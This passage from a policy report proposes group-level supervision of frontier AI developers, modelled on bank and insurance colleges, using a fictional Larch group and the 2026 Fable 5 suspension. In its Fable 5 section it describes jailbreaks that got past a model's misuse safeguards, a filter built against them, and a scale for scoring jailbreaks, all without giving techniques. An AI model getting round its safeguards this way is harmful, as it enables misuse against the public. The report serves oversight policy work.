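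Together, the entries show that the thief has the model that wrote the group's access-control software and could study that model to find the kinds of mistakes it makes. Larch AI's review of the software is therefore urgent, and a supervisor might reject the 31 August deadline. The supervisor can also compare the report with Harrow's statement and find out how many administrators could reach Model B, which Larch Holdings could not establish.

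The row on safety work shows a problem similar to double gearing. Larch Research has 30 testers, and none of the three plans for July to September needs more than 20. Each manager could honestly report having enough staff, but together the plans need 45 testers, 15 more than Larch Research has.

The row on what the group does not know is meant to correct a weakness in Form F, which lets companies that barely look for risks off too lightly. A company that must list its open questions will find it harder to present not knowing about risks as good news, although it may still fail to think of the right questions.

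### Can a group assess risks that it cannot add up?

Insurance groups can compare the capital they hold with the capital they need because both are amounts of money. AI risks such as a stolen model, a shortage of testers or a new shareholder have no common unit, so a supervisor could not calculate how far the Larch group falls short or set a level at which it must intervene.

Where numbers exist, they may also behave differently from capital. Suppose four companies each hold a copy of the same model, and each has a 2 percent chance of losing it to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the group loses at least one copy is:

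1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

Each of the four companies can truthfully report a 2 percent risk of theft while the group's risk is almost four times as high. In the earlier insurance example, diversification reduced the capital that the group needed. Spreading copies of a model among more companies instead tends to increase the group's risk, because stealing one copy is enough to obtain the weights. The group's risk would be only 2 percent if all four copies were always stolen together, but it can never be lower than the risk at the riskiest company.

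Nobody can measure the 2 percent reliably, so a law should not base a requirement on it. The calculation still justifies asking for the number of copies, which any group can count. A group can also count the people with access, the hours it takes to notice an intrusion, and the testers it has promised to each project. A supervisor can track each figure separately from quarter to quarter.

The objection does rule out a close copy of the group capital calculation. An AI assessment would have to resemble Form F and the descriptive parts of the ORSA, and would likewise depend on what the group chooses to write. Stress tests could partly make up for this. Larch Holdings could simulate a week-long loss of Harrow's services, or the theft of one copy, and record which company found out first and how much longer the others took.

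### Would it repeat existing reports?

Developers already file several documents with public authorities. In the EU, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). California requires summaries of risks from internal use. Starting in January 2027, New York and Illinois will require ownership statements.

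Little of Larch Holdings' report would appear in these filings. California's summaries come from the developer and might leave out how a sister company uses Model B. Larch Holdings is listed, so New York's ownership statement would name only owners of 50 percent or more and would omit Harrow. The theft would count as a critical safety incident in California only if it led to death or injury. Model B is not on sale in Europe, so it may have no provider there who must report.

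For a developer with no sister companies and no outside hosts, however, a group report would mostly repeat the developer's other filings. The law could exempt such a developer, or let it refer to those filings, as insurers do on NAIC's Form F. The reference should identify the exact passage, so that readers don't have to search a long safety framework for it.

### Sharing information with a competitor

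Harrow also sells rival developers' models. If Larch AI gave it a full copy of the group report, Harrow would learn about Model B's abilities and release date, and might pass this information on or change its own plans. An audit of Harrow could show Larch AI how much computing power its rivals rent. Competition law restricts exchanges like these because they can help competitors coordinate prices or the timing of releases.

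In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between competitors or narrowly permit them, according to Constantin. Anthropic has commercial reasons to want such permission, since Amodei also wants the industry to improve its models more slowly. But a developer that warns a rival about a security flaw takes some legal risk if nobody has defined what the two may discuss.

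The risk is smaller inside the Larch group. US antitrust law generally treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one business, so Larch Research can report freely to Larch Holdings. Harrow is the difficult case, so in the illustration it files its own statement. The supervisor sees both documents, but the companies do not see each other's. Harrow's director sits on Larch AI's board and could still read the report there, so the board would have to withhold the entries on unreleased models from that director.

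The two companies would still have to share some facts directly. When the intruder used the stolen password, Larch AI and Harrow needed to know within hours which machines that password could open. A law could name the facts that companies may exchange in an emergency, such as the account the intruder used, the time of entry and the files affected. The exception would not cover prices, customers or release dates.

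## Who could supervise an AI group across states and countries?

Larch Holdings' report would be of little use unless an authority could question it, compare it with what other authorities know, and act on what it finds. Bank supervisors can do this in a college because each already has legal powers over part of the group, applies rules that the others recognise, and is allowed to share confidential information with them. In late 2026, no authority clearly meets all three conditions for frontier AI.

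### Which authorities have powers over developers

| Authority | Can it demand models or documents? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US Commerce Department | No, developers volunteer them | No, though Commerce also controls exports |
| Offices in California, New York and Illinois | Only the filings that state law requires | No, but states can seek penalties for missing or false filings |
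| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, through the European Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | No, developers volunteer them | No |
| International network of such institutes | No | No |

CAISI tests models before release under agreements with developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit their models for 30 days of testing before general release. Lobbying reportedly cut that period from 90 days (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order deliberately avoids a licensing system (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The US government also keeps its testing rules private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), so foreign authorities cannot easily tell whether their own rules are comparable.

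The EU AI Office has the widest formal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model, impose fines, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. But these powers might not cover an unreleased model like Larch AI's Model B.

Britain's institute has tested frontier models since 2023, always with the developers' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had checked them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a US official's explanation that "they're American companies". In October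 the British government said the institute would keep its early access, but the AI minister would not promise that the arrangement would last, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop them among the gaps in UK regulation. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government has since October been seeking a law that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. A US developer could still refuse, and Britain could then do little except penalise the developer's British business.

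Members of the international network, launched in 2024, compare testing methods and run joint exercises. Membership gives them no power over a developer and no right to another member's secrets.

### What supervisors would do

Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should supervise developers as they supervise banks, with access to private information and discretion over how to respond.

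A legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials would start with regular reports and could then request more documents, interview staff or observe internal meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices among developers. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

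This approach would help with risks that no form covers. A supervisor who learned that Larch Research was using Model B to write access-control software could ask who had checked the code, even if no rule mentioned such software. Wills accepts that discretion has drawbacks. Companies cannot always tell in advance what officials will want, officials may act arbitrarily or extend their work into other subjects, and hackers may target the information supervisors collect.

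Bank supervisors assign permanent teams to the largest groups. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. The main argument for doing the same in AI is that dangers can arise at any time. A developer can prepare for a test before each release, but it may already have used the model internally for months to write code or train other models. A permanent team could follow that work and learn what each company in the group does. The cost would be manageable because only a handful of developers would need one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a dedicated team modelled on the Federal Reserve's.

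Permanent teams also increase the risk of capture, in which officials start to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Some may hope for a better-paid job at the company, and others may adopt its view of risk after years of working with its staff. ARI would rotate examiners and put restrictions on them joining companies they have examined. Rotation does mean that each new examiner has to learn the group's structure. Supervisors can also examine one subject, such as the security of model weights, at every developer at once, which makes an unusually lenient team easier to spot.

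### Proposals for an industry-funded US body

Six teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would need 90 to 120 people. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so staffing the teams entirely with such engineers would cost $90 million to $120 million a year. Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. This is one reason Thomas and others want an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under SEC supervision.

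Google proposed a version for AI in June 2026, and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, published his own in July. The same month, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this type, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The companies have so far made only voluntary commitments. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees these as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step.

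Thomas gives the most detailed design:

- Developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to follow the body's rules, including for models they use only internally.
- Independent board members would outnumber those from industry by two or three.
- A federal supervisor, built from part of CAISI, would approve every rule and could write its own if the body failed to act.
- Providers of computing power would pay a charge and pass it on to their customers, so that the body would not depend on any one developer's money.

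Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no votes or board seats. Thomas's reasons are that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on US rules. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model only if the body had certified the US version. If the model's weights were public, the US company deploying it would have to use a version on an official register and attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. The rules could thus cover ByteDance's models, at least for business customers, even though the body would have no authority over ByteDance in China. Thomas concedes that determined individuals would get around the rules.

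Ownership ties would complicate the voting. Google owns part of Anthropic and would probably vote with it for the industry's board members. Thomas sees independent members as a defence against such blocs, but the body would first have to know about the ties, and Google is not on Anthropic's list of major shareholders.

Critics doubt that an industry-funded body can be independent of the industry. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a substitute for public oversight. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the credit ratings that bond issuers paid for before 2008. They would let developers fund shared testing tools but not standard-setting. ARI would have government examiners do the checking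 from the start and let private firms share the work only once there were enough qualified firms.

Thomas replies that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board may be better protected from politics than any regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. These are good arguments about political pressure, but they do not address the concern about industry pressure. A private body would also be an awkward member of a college, because the law may bar foreign authorities from sharing secrets with it. Its federal supervisor would probably have to take the seat instead.

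### Could each country test its own developers?

According to Thomas, Google's long-term idea is for each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. If six countries each wanted 30 days with a model, one after another, they would delay its release by 180 days, compared with 30 under mutual recognition. The home authority would also find it easier to get clearances and visit the developer's offices.

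The idea resembles home and host supervision of banks, but it would give the host less power. A host bank supervisor supervises the local subsidiary and can make it keep capital in the country. An AI developer's local subsidiary may be only a sales office, like Larch Ireland, while the model runs on computers elsewhere. A host that distrusted the home country's tests would have few options besides blocking the model or accepting it.

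Recognition also depends on the quality of the home authority. When France accepted the OTS as AIG's home supervisor, it relied on an agency that did not understand AIG's derivatives business. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, says that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, recognizing CAISI would mean that Britain relied on a tester with less overall capacity than its own.

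It is also hard to define which companies are a country's own. Google DeepMind began as a London company and has a US parent, so Britain and the United States could both claim to be its home. Under mutual recognition, a country with no frontier developer would have to accept other countries' approvals without ever issuing one that they needed. The arrangement would be safer if the host country could see the test results, repeat a few tests and withdraw its recognition for stated reasons. The home and host countries would then need regular contact, as in a supervisory college.

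### What foreign authorities and customers heard about Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Three days after the release, the US government cut off foreign access to both.

A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, triggered the restrictions. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A US official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Commerce Department then required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls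 of this kind. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Who | What they heard |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, without details of the security concern, and verbal evidence of one jailbreak |
| Customers | Anthropic's public statement that both models were going offline at once, with no return date |
| European users, including official bodies | No advance notice and no timetable |
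| British government | After asking for an exemption, reports that there was "zero chance" of one |
| Public | The text of the letter, when Bloomberg published it on 16 June |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the effect in Europe, where NATO was among those that lost access. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation. Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported the Commission's view that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission had to negotiate with the White House to get access back. In Britain's case, the refusal came from an unnamed source in the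 press. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* added that US officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives only the model's answers, never its weights or code, so it is unclear that anything was exported. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the government probably did not mean to cut off Europe, and restricted foreigners' access because export control was the only legal tool available. That is plausible, since Americans lost access too.

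The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small, but it says that CAISI tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

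A college could have brought the evidence together sooner. British testers had examined the safeguards before the launch, and one said publicly on 9 June that his team had built a jailbreak within hours, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The testers could have told CAISI on a call whether Amazon's technique was new and how much it added to what attackers could already do. Members would have needed a common scale to make that assessment. Anthropic has since proposed one that scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

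The college could also have given European cyber defenders a few hours' notice and one official to ask about the timetable. But it could not have overruled the US government. British testers still could not have rerun their experiments after 12 June, because the controls also applied to foreign governments. Members would have needed an exemption for their testers in advance.

The underlying problem was that the United States had no orderly way to pause a release, and a college would not have fixed that either. ARI's proposal would allow an emergency order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. With that power, officials could have paused Fable 5 for everyone while testers examined the jailbreak, without treating allies as a separate threat.

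### A lead state for California, New York and Illinois

The two designs below are this report's own illustrations. In the first, the three states with frontier AI laws would choose a lead state for each developer, much as insurance regulators do for each insurance group. The lead state would send the developer one set of questions, combine the answers with the three states' filings, and write a yearly summary of the whole group. Each state would keep its own powers.

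The three laws require filings that complement one another. For the Larch group, California would receive summaries of risks from Larch AI's internal use of its models, New York would have the ownership statement, and from 2028 Illinois could learn from the auditor whether Harrow had refused to share its security logs. Someone who read all three filings could ask Larch Holdings which outside companies held Model B, and would have a better reason to ask than an office that saw only one.

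California would be the natural lead for developers based there, and New York could draft the common questions because its office can write rules. SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas, so the states would have to choose a lead for xAI on other grounds, such as staff or expertise.

The AI offices would lack the insurance regulators' shared handbooks and long experience exchanging confidential files. They would have to start with a written confidentiality agreement, and might need new laws to carry it out.

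There are several arguments against the arrangement:

- **National security.** State staff may lack the clearances to see federal test results. A lead state could judge Larch's controls without knowing how dangerous Model B is.
- **Rivalry with China.** The Trump administration worries that regulation will cost the United States its lead, and in December 2025 the president signed an order to curb state AI laws. Coordination would answer part of this complaint by reducing duplicate questions, but it would not protect the states from a federal law that overrode theirs.
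- **California's own interest.** The state gains jobs and tax revenue from its developers and may hesitate to act against them. New York and Illinois could still act alone, which is a good reason for them to keep their powers.
- **Staffing.** One engineer at Thomas's figure of $1 million costs as much as eight senior analysts at the top of the NAIC's pay guidelines. The states could share a few specialists, but three small offices might still depend on developers to explain their own technology.

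The arrangement seems worth trying, since most of it would cost little and an agreement could leave each state free to withdraw. Its members should not claim to judge a model's most dangerous abilities, because only a federal tester with security clearances could do that.

### A small college of allied authorities

The second design is a college for each major developer. For a US developer, the core members would be the British institute, the EU AI Office, and CAISI or whichever US agency eventually supervises the developer. Japan and South Korea could join a wider group. Nguyen and colleagues make a related proposal to give allied governments seats in the US body, because authorities in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would otherwise be reluctant to accept its standards. A college would let those governments keep their own powers and could be set up before the US body exists.

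Members would not need copies of the model weights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure for the US body, and a college could use the same levels.

| Level | Example from the Larch theft | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified rating | The theft is severe and affects one unreleased model | All members |
| Company-confidential finding | The intruder used a Harrow administrator's password | Core members that can protect the information |
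| Classified detail | Which computer systems Model B can break into | The home authority, and allies under existing intelligence agreements |

The members would agree in advance to warn one another before restricting a model abroad, unless the warning would increase the danger. They would also keep a current list of each group's companies, hosts and large investors. Without it, the European member might know about Larch Ireland and the American member about Harrow, while neither knew that Larch Research held Model B.

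National security is the most serious objection. US officials have said their policy is to review every new frontier model before allies see it, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies. Each new member would give spies another place to attack. The college could reduce this risk by limiting most exchanges to ratings and contact details, but its other members would then rely heavily on what the home authority told them, as Kaupthing's host supervisors did.

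ByteDance's home authority would be Chinese, so a college of US allies could not supervise the whole group. If China joined, the other members would probably stop sharing anything sensitive. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing gap between the two countries. A separate emergency channel with China could still carry warnings about stolen or uncontrolled models without giving China access to the allies' files. Chatham House lists such channels among the minimum needs of global governance, alongside monitoring and information sharing.

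The United States would also have an interest in protecting its own companies. A home authority may delay sharing bad news about a developer it regards as a national asset, just as a bank's home supervisor may delay in the hope that the bank recovers. After the Fable 5 restrictions, French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the French AI developer. A European authority that learned early of a US model's faults might also face pressure to use that information in Mistral's favour. The agreement would have to restrict the use of shared information to safety work, and members would have to trust one another to comply.

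Even if governments agreed to the plan, there might be too few staff to carry it out. Six developers would mean six colleges, and the same few testers in Washington, London and Brussels would have to prepare for all of them. One set of meetings with a session on each developer would be more realistic, and it would help members notice weaknesses that several developers share, which a college for one company could miss. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a US government clearinghouse for the same purpose. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to it, and it would pass the reports to the specialists best able to respond.

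The authorities could start with an emergency contact list, a common severity scale and a licence exemption for one another's testers, rather than a full college. These measures would address the worst failures of communication over Fable 5. Only the United States can grant the exemption for American models, so the plan depends on whether it thinks allied testers help its own security.
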